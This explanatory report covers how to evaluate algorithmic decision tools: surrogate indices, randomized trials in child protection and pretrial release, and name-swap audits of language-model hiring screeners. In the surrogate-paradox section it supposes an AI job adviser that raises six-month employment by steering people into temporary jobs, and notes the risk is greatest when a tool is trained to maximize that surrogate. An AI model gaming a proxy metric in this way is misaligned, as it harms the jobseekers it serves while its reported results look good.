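Few agencies can wait nine years before deciding whether to keep a system. They can instead use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that predicts a later one, such as employment after six months for earnings after ten years. A single surrogate is often a poor guide, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction:

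1. Take an earlier group of people for whom both the early and the late outcomes are known. Nobody needs to know which of them received the treatment.
2. Use their records to estimate how the late outcome depends on the early outcomes and on background traits such as age and past earnings.
3. Run a trial of the new programme and collect only the early outcomes.
4. Predict each participant's late outcome with the formula from step 2.
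5. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group.

If $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early outcomes and $X$ the background traits, the surrogate index is the expected late outcome in the earlier group:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

With $n_1$ treated people and $n_0$ controls in a simple randomized trial, the estimated long-term effect is

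$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{treated}}\hat{\mu}(S_i,X_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{controls}}\hat{\mu}(S_i,X_i)$$

Suppose that among past jobseekers, 70% of those with a job at six months were in work five years later, compared with 40% of the others. Having a job at six months then adds 30 percentage points to a person's predicted chance of working at five years. If a new programme raises six-month employment by 10 points, the index predicts a 3-point rise in employment at five years.

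The method needs three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the treated and control groups are comparable once researchers adjust for background traits, which a lottery guarantees. Surrogacy means that, among people with the same early outcomes and traits, knowing who was treated does not help predict the late outcome. This fails if the programme also affects the late outcome through something nobody measured, such as confidence. Comparability means that early outcomes predict late ones in the trial just as they did in the earlier group, which might not hold if there was a recession between the two.

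Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden trait affects both the early and the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such traits can make the index overestimate long-term effects. For example, motivated people find jobs early and keep them. Part of the 30-point advantage of early jobholders then reflects their motivation, which a programme that gives people early jobs will not supply.

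### The test on California's GAIN programme

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a lottery had put 4,405 people into the programme and 1,040 into a control group, and researchers had followed both groups for nine years. Over those nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

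The team then set Riverside's long-term results aside and tried to predict them. Their earlier group was 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they did not look at who had been in the programme. The table compares the index with a naive method that assumes the early effect will last.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
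| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 36 (the full nine years) | 6.4 | 5.8 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so the effect was large at first and then faded. After 18 months, the naive estimate was almost twice the true figure, while the index was within half a point of it. An agency using the index could have had its answer seven and a half years sooner.

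The index was also more precise, because predictions leave out much of the later chance variation in real outcomes. Athey and colleagues report that the standard error fell by 35%, about as much as it would with a sample 2.4 times the size. This gain is real only if the assumptions hold, because the standard error doesn't measure bias.

The test was a little easier than it sounds because the outcome, average employment over all nine years, included the 18 months of data already used in the index. Those months supplied about 30% of the total effect. For the other seven and a half years, the published figures imply a predicted effect of 5.0 points and a true effect of 5.3, so the index still forecast well.

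The team also used the late outcomes to test the assumptions. Surrogacy held reasonably well from about the fourth quarter. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside later had an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same early record. Subtracting the control group's outcomes from the treated group's cancels out a uniform gap like this, which may be why the estimate was still accurate.

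An agency using the index on a new programme cannot run these tests, because the late outcomes don't exist yet. Without surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The agency therefore has to base its trust in the index on earlier programmes where it worked, and Athey and colleagues propose a public library of such cases. In a commercial setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, index estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximized revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

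### When the early measure improves and the outcome gets worse

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure that is normally associated with good outcomes and still do harm overall. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a medical example. Regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Follow-up trials then found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

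The same could happen with a new AI adviser in a job centre. Suppose it raises employment at six months by steering people into temporary jobs, and some of them give up training to take one.

| | Old advice | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| In work at six months | 40% | 50% |
| Of these, in work after five years | 70% | 54% |
| Of the others, in work after five years | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone, in work after five years: predicted | 52% | 55% |
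| Everyone, in work after five years: actual | 52% | 47% |

The index predicts a gain of 3 points, but the tool causes a loss of 5. No one could detect this from the early data. Even among people advised by the new tool, those who have a job early on do better later than those who don't, so the surrogate still looks sound.

Also measuring contract length and earnings would probably expose the problem, since temporary jobs would score badly on both. The risk is greatest when developers train a system to maximize the surrogate itself. A tool rewarded for six-month employment will tend to find whatever raises it, including routes that few past jobseekers took and on which the index has little information.

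Early harm can also reverse. Davis Vanguard's *New York Bail Reform Law Did Not Increase Crime Rates, Report Finds* (2025) describes a study of people whose cases were no longer eligible for bail. In a high-risk group, re-arrests rose by 6.6% in the short term, but over two years felony re-arrests were lower than in the comparison group. The study did not assign people at random, so other changes may explain part of the reversal.

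### Child protection in Colorado

Grimon and Mills's trial is among the best tests of a decision aid against later outcomes. Child-protection workers in a large Colorado county meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They have a few minutes for each case and investigate about 30%. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. It calculates the score mostly from the family's past contact with the agency and does not use the new allegation.

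From November 2020 to March 2022, a lottery decided for each household whether the team could see the scores. If someone reported the family again, it stayed in the same group. This matters for follow-up because the average child in the trial had more than two reports, and a new draw for each report would have mixed the groups. Some mixing still occurred because families split and merge. In the sample used for health outcomes, the tool was available for 61 control children.

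The trial covered 4,681 children. For health outcomes, the researchers used the 3,431 who entered in the first year, each with at least eight months of later hospital records. Children in the control group averaged 0.21 hospital visits for injuries. Children in the group with the tool available averaged 0.06 fewer, a 29% reduction. The margin of error is wide, from about 6% to 51%.

The fall in injuries is imperfect evidence of a fall in abuse. Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment were rare, at 13 per 1,000 children, and did not change detectably. The researchers rely instead on an index of five kinds of hospital visit, which improved by 0.06 standard deviations, and on a drop in the share of children with the worst records. They had not originally planned to restrict the sample to the first year, but they report similar results for all the children. The finding is promising, and a second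 county should try to replicate it.

Staff using the tool investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm than those that teams without the tool left uninvestigated, so the teams with it were choosing better. Notes from the meetings suggest that a ready-made summary of the family's history let staff focus more on the new allegation and on who had custody.

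The tool also seems to have narrowed a racial gap. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than other children to be investigated without the tool, but about equally likely with it. Some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

### Pretrial release in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a judge in a Wisconsin trial saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. The researchers planned to track each arrested person for two years. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, estimates the risk that someone will miss a court date, be accused of a new crime or be accused of a violent one. It comes with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

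Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported on the first 1,891 people, each followed for 12 months.

| | Judge without score (943 people) | Judge with score (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2% | 6.3% |

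Chance could easily produce any of these differences. But the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, because it could reliably detect only changes of about 6 points or more in new criminal activity.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to test whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate. Nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done without it, which is called the selective labels problem. But because of the lottery, both groups contain about the same number of people who would offend if released without bail. If fewer of those released without bail offend in the group with scores, the judge must have set bail for more of the people who would have offended. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in errors between the two groups, but not the total in either.

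In the trial, showing the judge the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly improve her decisions. She agreed with it in 75.5% of cases when she could see it and 69.9% when she could not, so it changed few decisions. Following the score automatically would have imposed cash bail on about 36% of people instead of 25%, and would have led to more unnecessary bail. These figures cover about 40% of the trial's cases. Dyevre's review *Man and Machine* (2026) similarly concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

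Outcome records can also be unstable. For the same 1,891 people, the share who missed a court date is about 29% in the first study and 18% in the second, which used an updated version of the data.

### Jobseekers whose caseworkers ignored the tool

The largest randomized trial of a tool for jobseekers is probably a Swiss pilot. It covered 35,390 jobseekers in 2005 and 2006, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. The system predicted how each person would fare in each available programme and based its advice on those predictions. Half the caseworkers in the pilot offices had the system, but they kept full discretion and largely ignored its advice. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2007) reports the results.

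The trial was sound, but it could not have shown whether the predictions were good, even with a longer follow-up. If a tool changes only one decision in 20, detecting its average effect on employment takes 400 times as many people as if it changed every decision. An agency should therefore check in the first weeks whether staff use a tool before it pays for years of follow-up. In Colorado, where workers had helped design the tool, workers recorded the score in at least 73% of cases.

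*Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers*, a field experiment on unemployment insurance registered in June 2026, may provide new evidence on jobseekers.

### Results for a model that no longer exists

A vendor that updates its model every quarter will have released 20 versions by the time a five-year result is available. Public agencies update their models less often but have the same problem. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a child-protection tool in 2016. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) contains both an impact evaluation of the tool and the methodology for version 2, each dated April 2019.

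Some findings about one version of a tool still apply to later versions. One is whether the target was a good choice. The Allegheny and Colorado tools both predict removal from the home, which depends on how agencies and courts behave as well as on how much danger a child is in. Any new model with the same target has the same weakness, however accurate it is. Gaps in the data also persist, because a better algorithm cannot supply the missing history of a family new to the county. Lessons about workflow may last longest, such as the effect of showing staff the score before rather than after they form an opinion, or of letting them ignore it.

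Error rates, cut-offs and the treatment of particular groups don't carry over from one version of a system to the next. The size of the effect on people doesn't either, since people may trust a new version more or less than the old one. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model, on the Dane County cases and found it harsher than the judge, but this result is weak evidence about current language models.

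Their method offers a partial remedy, because researchers could run a current model on the same stored cases and estimate a range for how its errors compare with the judge's. The range is narrow when the model and the judge mostly agree, and widens as they disagree more often.

An agency can also count how often two versions of a tool disagree. If they give the same recommendation in 95% of cases, and staff respond to the recommendation in the same way, the rate of any yes-or-no outcome can differ by at most 5 percentage points between them. This limit is reassuring if the tool has a 20-point effect, but too loose to help if the effect is 2 points.

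The surrogate index goes out of date more slowly than the model it is used to assess, because it describes how early outcomes relate to late ones. An agency can use an index built from data on people it advised ten years ago to assess this year's model after 18 months. It then needs to keep following some of the people the new model advised, in case that relationship has changed.

### What the waiting costs

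Linking records introduces errors. If one record in ten belongs to the wrong person, the measured effect shrinks by about a tenth, and the study needs 23% more people to detect it. Failing to link a record can be worse, because a child whose hospital record is missed looks the same in the data as a child who was never hurt.

Linking records also creates a sensitive file, because someone has to hold names and birth dates together with risk scores and medical histories, at least long enough to match them. In Colorado, the tool's developers ran all the data processing and scoring on state servers to protect privacy, and the researchers worked with limited or de-identified hospital data. Collecting less data protects people but leaves gaps in the records. The county had no record of race for 29% of the children or of ethnicity for 34%, which weakens any check on whether the tool treats groups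 differently.

When people drop out of the data, a course can appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose a course does nothing, and half of the 1,000 people who took it and half of the 1,000 who didn't are in work after five years. If researchers lose touch with a fifth of the jobless people who took the course and with nobody else, they will find an employment rate of 56% among those who took it and 50% among those who didn't. Administrative records usually lose fewer people than surveys, but state payroll records generally miss people who move away or work for themselves.

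The greatest harm may fall on people in whichever group is worse off. If the Colorado estimate is right and about half of the 3,431 children were in the control group, the children in that group had roughly 100 more hospital visits for injuries than they would have had with the tool. Nobody knew this at the time, and if the tool had been harmful, the other half would have been worse off. Trial planners can limit the harm by having independent monitors check the results on fixed dates and stop the trial if there is strong evidence that one group is doing worse. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so the monitors need a stricter standard of proof than they would for a single final test.

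The agency can also end the comparison by extending the tool to everyone. When the Colorado trial finished, the county opened the tool to every new report, including those about control children, so a clean five-year result is no longer possible. Dane County did much the same, announcing in a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that all eligible defendants in custody would get a score from 3 January 2020. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), the council was due to hear the trial's results in January 2024, four years after that change.

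## Correspondence audits of AI screening systems

In a correspondence audit, the response to each matched application is the outcome, so the auditor doesn't have to wait to see how anyone performs in a job.

### Matched applications to human employers

Researchers in Britain were sending out matched applications by around 1970. In the best-known study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in reply to over 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Employment records could not show whether employers discriminated by race, because a gap between Black and White applicants might reflect differences that employers could see and researchers could not. Earlier researchers had also sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the purpose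 of the study. They also cost so much that studies could use only a few pairs, and one bad match could determine the result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés and sorted them into better and worse. They usually sent an employer two of each, and randomly gave one of each a distinctively Black name. They chose the names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked people in Chicago which race they associated with each name. They then dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but many people don't perceive that way.

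Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. A White name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Better résumés raised callbacks by nearly 30% for applicants with White names, but by less for applicants with Black names.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the test on a much larger scale, sending over 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

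About 13,000 applications would have been enough to detect a gap of that size, according to the sample-size formula for holdouts. Kline and colleagues needed more because they also wanted to know which companies discriminated. They aimed to send eight applications for each of 125 jobs at every company, with each job in a different county. With those 1,000 applications, researchers can reliably detect only a gap of about 7.6 points at one company, or a somewhat smaller gap if they compare applicants for the same job. Kline and colleagues therefore combined each company's results with the pattern across all 108. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants and expected at most about one of these findings to be false. The most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

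Men and women had the same average contact rate only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so an audit that pooled the companies would have found no sex discrimination.

The study also took up employers' time. They tried to contact about 20,000 of the applicants, none of whom existed.

### Running the test on a language model

A language model can screen tens of thousands of invented applicants without using any recruiter's time. It can also process each application in a separate query, so two applicants can be identical in everything but their names. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do this with recruiters, who would notice two identical résumés under different names. They instead varied the rest of each résumé and assigned names at random to even out the differences.

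In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They also set the models to always give the most probable answer, which removes most random variation.

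OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it advanced only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in callback rates is therefore

$$\frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12\ \text{percentage points}$$

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the pairs with matching answers, because they carry no information about the effect of the name. If names made no difference, each of the other 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour the White name, give or take 19. The observed 953 is almost 14 times that margin above 698. With $b$ pairs favouring one group and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

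$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 185.6$$

Subtracting 1 is a small correction for counting pairs in whole numbers. If the names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so 185.6 leaves no real doubt that they mattered.

Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, favoured the White name in 381 pairs and the Black name in 527, a gap of 0.61 percentage points. If the 48,048 applicants had been unrelated, the standard error would have been about 0.46 points, too large to distinguish the gap from chance. With pairs, it is about 0.13 points, and McNemar's statistic is 23. The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues repeated their analysis treating each job as one unit and reached the same conclusions.

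This kind of audit is cheap. Testing one model on 24,024 pairs costs about \$24 if each query uses 500 tokens (short pieces of text) and a million tokens cost \$1.

### Newer models

| Model | Released | Applicants advanced | Race gap (White minus Black), points | Gender gap (men minus women), points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (could be chance) | −5.80 |
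| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (could be chance) | +0.11 (could be chance) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, seven clearly favoured Black names and four had no detectable gap. The other two, Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, slightly favoured Black names, but with 14 models tested, results that weak could be due to chance. Ten of the 12 newer models with complete gender results favoured women.

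Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The newer models differ from GPT-3.5-turbo, but that was the only 2023 model tested, so the results are weak evidence of how other models from that year would have behaved.

The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is nearly the same as the 2.1 that Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but those employers contacted only 24% of applicants, while the model advanced 91%. The model rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names. An employer with more applicants than interview slots would need it to reject many more of them, and the gap could then be larger or smaller.

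The names are another possible problem. Gao and colleagues took them from the lists in the two earlier studies, and the 2004 list is famous. A model trained on academic papers and news may associate "Lakisha" and "Jamal" with discrimination research and treat them differently from less famous names.

### Why audits disagree

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also tested GPT-3.5 in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* and found that it slightly favoured women and applicants who were not White, the opposite of Gao and colleagues' result. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, and they gave it very different tasks.

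Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, as they explain in an earlier draft, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. They obtained 1,373 applications through a public records request and used the 801 that had both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They also removed contradictory details, such as a mention of a husband. The models processed the résumé and a transcript of the interview, summarized the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, and gave a rating from 1 to 5. The models in Gao and colleagues' study were given a short profile and answered with one word.

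The wording of the instructions is probably not the main reason for the difference. Gaebler and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 with four reworded prompts, without the summary, without the interview, with an instruction to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, and with the name of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time. But all these tests used teaching applications, so the type of job could still be a reason.

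The gap in callbacks also depends on how many applicants score close to the cut-off. If a White name adds one point to a score out of 100, it changes the decision only for applicants within a point of the cut-off. If 3% of applicants are that close, the gap is 3 percentage points, and if nobody is, the gap is zero. In the supplemental material to their study of 11 models, Gaebler and colleagues report that the differences in ratings would lead to hiring gaps of a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the strictest cut-offs.

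*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) reports that in Wilson and Caliskan's (2024) study, AI models preferred résumés with White names to those with Black names in 85% of tests, and the bias was worst against Black men. The models ranked résumés by how closely each one matched a job description, which is a third kind of task. The 85% measures how often the models preferred White names, not by how much. A model that always scored White names 0.01 points higher would reach 100% and might never change who gets an interview. Among the pairs in which the name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer, 68% favoured the White name, but those pairs were only 6% of the total.

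Race and gender can also interact. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men with identical qualifications. If a model favours Black women and penalizes Black men, the race gap averaged over men and women could be zero.

Gao's and Gaebler's teams both suspect that the newer preferences come from post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to remove bias, but neither tested this. Testing it directly would mean running the same audit on one model before and after post-training, which usually requires the developer's cooperation. In the meantime, an employer can't rely on an audit of another model, or of the same model doing another task. It has to test the model, instructions and cut-off that it uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

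### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

A name swap measures whether a trait changes the decision when everything else stays the same. US regulators also look at whether a hiring procedure selects some groups much less often than others, whatever the reason. They call this adverse impact. Under the four-fifths rule, an investigator compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group:

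$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

A ratio below 0.8 can lead to an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant. For example, if a screener recommends 116 of 200 White applicants (58%) and 13 of 30 Black applicants (43%), the ratio is 0.75. But the difference is only 1.5 standard errors, below the required 1.96, so this job would not be flagged. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the difference would be 4.8 standard errors and the job would be flagged.

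Most of the gaps from name swaps would pass the four-fifths rule. The ratio is 0.92 for the employers in Kline and colleagues' study and about 0.98 for GPT-3.5-turbo. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study it was 0.67, which would fail. Of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, only Claude 3 Haiku fails, with a ratio of about 0.79 for men. A name effect that passes the rule can still be unlawful. Kline and colleagues point out that an employer influenced by an applicant's perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, which the Civil Rights Act prohibits even when the effect is small.

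A 2025 executive order put adverse impact liability under scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues write that the order's effect on employment policy is still unclear.

Their study of 156 employers applies the rule to a real screening system. The vendor, pymetrics, has applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from December 2018 to December 2022.

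Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately. When Bommasani and colleagues did the same, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, or 17.6% without the correction for testing hundreds of positions. The positions in the 10.6% group received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

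A screening system can pass an audit overall but fail it for some jobs. Suppose ten jobs each get the same numbers of Black and White applicants, and the system recommends White applicants at the same rate for every job. If it recommends Black applicants at 0.6 times the White rate for one job and 0.95 times for the other nine, the overall ratio is about 0.92.

The true number of affected positions may be higher, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race and the study left out positions where fewer than 30 did. But the study has no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so it can't show whether a model for one of these positions was picking up real differences in ability or irrelevant differences in how people play games.

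### What a name swap would have missed

The pymetrics models did not take names as input. If an auditor had submitted the same game results under a White and a Black name, the scores would have been identical, and the audit would have missed the adverse impact in one position in ten.

Removing names from résumés has a similar weakness. When Gaebler and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still infer race and gender from the remaining text almost as well as before. A screener given résumés without names can therefore pass a name-swap audit and still treat groups differently based on other clues, such as past jobs or dialect.

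Name-swap audits can also miss indirect discrimination by benefit agencies. The Dutch student-finance agency's risk scores were indirectly discriminatory, but names were not among the three criteria, so swapping Dutch and Turkish names would not have changed any score.

A name-swap audit usually tests one decision at a time, so it also can't show how often the same person fails everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues could study this because pymetrics had stored applicants' game results, and its models always give the same score for the same input. They asked the company to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through each of 495 models, and got usable results for 939 applicants. This produced about 465,000 decisions, most for jobs the person had never applied for.

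Every applicant passed at least 52 of the 495 models. Because nobody applies for that many kinds of job, the researchers also looked at a narrower set for each person, made up of the models that had screened that person and any others that had screened some of the same applicants. A person would have had to apply to 25 of these to reduce the chance of failing everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

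For comparison, Bommasani's team used data from Kline and colleagues, grouping similar invented applicants and counting how often all the employers rejected them. This happened about as often as it would if the employers had decided independently. This suggests that repeated rejection has more to do with sharing a vendor than with hiring in general, although the two studies differ in jobs, countries and selection rates.

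An advantage of name swaps over records is that when a swap changes the decision, the name must be the cause. The pymetrics records cover real applicants and real decisions, but the groups in them may differ in many ways. An employer that wants to rule out both discrimination by name and unequal outcomes between groups needs both tests.

### Can the screener tell good applicants from bad?

A screener that picked applicants at random, or gave every applicant a score of 90 out of 100, would show no bias in a large enough audit. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and tested for it in the free versions of eight chatbots available in mid-2025.

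Webster wrote résumés for a finance manager, a human-resources manager and a bank call-centre manager, and had each chatbot rate them for jobs that did and didn't fit. These are the scores out of 100 for a job as a human-resources manager:

| Résumé | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-resources manager | 83 | 92 |
| Bank call-centre manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

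Grok had looked almost perfectly neutral in the name test, giving two of the three résumés the same average score for every racial and gender group, but its scores also hardly depended on whether the applicant had relevant experience. Webster also wrote a service worker's résumé full of misplaced finance terms, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. These words alone strongly affected how some chatbots rated the applicant for a job as finance director.

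The study is a poor guide to today's chatbots because it used only three occupations and one set of instructions, and vendors have since replaced the models it tested. The method is still useful, though not entirely new. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out better and worse résumés partly to see whether employers responded to quality, and found that they did.

Comparing groups does not reveal errors that affect all of them equally. Webster found one such error by also testing a version of each résumé with the name removed. The faster version of Google's Gemini scored the weakest résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name, whichever group the name suggested, and a comparison of Black and White names would have missed most of that drop.

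Auditors can test for other shared errors by changing other details. For example, they could add a two-year career break to half of the résumés, or submit the same text in two file formats. Webster describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues that compared file formats in Humantic AI and Crystal, two commercial products that predict personality, and found that the format substantially affected the results. An auditor can easily test a hundred details, but about five will seem to matter by chance alone unless she uses a stricter threshold than the usual 5% significance level. She will also miss the effect of any detail she doesn't think to test.

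Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) test for both bias and competence in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of the team work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They used language models to write résumés for 100 invented candidates, some suited to the job and some not, and nine altered versions of each résumé that signalled traits such as age, disability or place of residence. The audit can therefore detect when a system promotes an unqualified candidate or demotes a qualified one.

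In Yashwant and colleagues' example, the changes in candidates' scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits they had set. Two measures of the ranking gave borderline results, one of them for the neutral résumés with no trait added. A trait can't have caused the result in the neutral group, so auditors shouldn't treat every borderline result as bias. Yashwant and colleagues also warn that a model asked to add a disability to a résumé may also weaken the qualifications. An auditor should therefore check that the qualifications match across versions.

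None of these tests can show which of two plausible applicants would do the job better. Webster's mismatched résumés are easy cases, and a model that handles them may still be poor at choosing between qualified people. An employer needs outcomes from real hires, as in a holdout, to test how well the model makes that choice.

### The model and the product

Most audits of language models send instructions written by researchers directly to a model. A hiring product may add its own instructions, remove names before scoring, check for required qualifications or combine the model's rating with other scores. Any of these steps can remove a bias or create one. Gao and colleagues' one-word test is very different from such a product, and so is Webster's test, which imitates a manager who pastes résumés into a free chatbot. Some managers do this, but Webster's result doesn't transfer to a vendor's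 system.

Kline and colleagues sent applications through each company's own website, so their method tests the software and the recruiters together and can't separate their effects. Their best evidence about the software is that racial gaps were similar across the outside firms that run the companies' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies. The applications date from 2019 to 2021, before employers had today's language models.

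The most informative audit would run matched applications through a copy of the live system, with its real settings, and record the result of every step. An employer or vendor can do this without contacting anyone, but outsiders need permission. The vendor pymetrics voluntarily gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that barred the company from editing or vetoing their research. The researchers worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same.

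### Matched cases outside hiring

Correspondence audits work wherever someone makes decisions based on documents. Researchers have used them to study discrimination in housing and in prosecutors' decisions, and New York City's human rights commission has helped run matched tests of landlords. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a language model making a range of decisions about people, and Gaebler and colleagues describe the disparities in that study as similar to those they found. There is much less evidence on benefit claims and policy advice.

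A benefit agency could run such a test on its own records. It would copy 10,000 stored claims, change only the claimant's nationality or marital status, score both versions and apply McNemar's test to the pairs in which only one version is flagged. Claimants would not have to spend any time on the test. The agency would have to restrict it to traits that the rules treat as irrelevant. If a benefit depends on household income, for example, changing "single" to "married" changes what the claimant is entitled to, so a different score may be correct.

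Matched pairs are harder to construct for policy questions. An auditor could attribute the same tax bill first to one party and then to its rival, and ask a model each time whether the bill would raise employment. If the forecasts differ consistently, the model is probably responding to the party label. But the party is relevant to whether the bill will pass, because one party may have a majority. Country names are even harder to vary. A job-guarantee scheme may well work better in a country with a capable civil service, so a model that gives different forecasts for Denmark and Chad is not necessarily biased.

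Swaps can detect favouritism in policy advice, but they can't show whether the advice is good, because a model that gives both parties the same mistaken forecast passes the test.

### Legal risks and practical obstacles

Testing a model through a developer's paid service raises few legal problems, but testing an employer's live system is riskier because it means submitting applications from people who don't exist.

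According to Kline and colleagues, the legal standing of organizations that run correspondence audits is unresolved in the United States. It is also unclear whether audit statistics would be enough to win a discrimination case, though they could help regulators decide whom to investigate. An audit that finds no bias can't rule out discrimination by an employer, because bias may arise later in hiring or affect applicants whose qualifications differ from those of the fictitious applicants.

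Many hiring websites also prohibit false information in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring sites, a federal district court ruled that breaking such terms is not in itself a crime under the US computer-fraud law. The ruling eased the most serious threat, criminal prosecution, but it does not bind other courts. A website can still close a tester's accounts and might sue for breach of contract.

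Technical barriers can stop an audit. Kline and colleagues could include only companies with an easily accessible application website, and new barriers forced them to drop some companies partway through the study. They also left one or two days between pairs of applications to avoid detection. An AI system that checks identities or requires a video interview would be much harder to test with invented applicants. If companies with such barriers discriminate more or less than others, outside audits will give a biased estimate of discrimination across the market.

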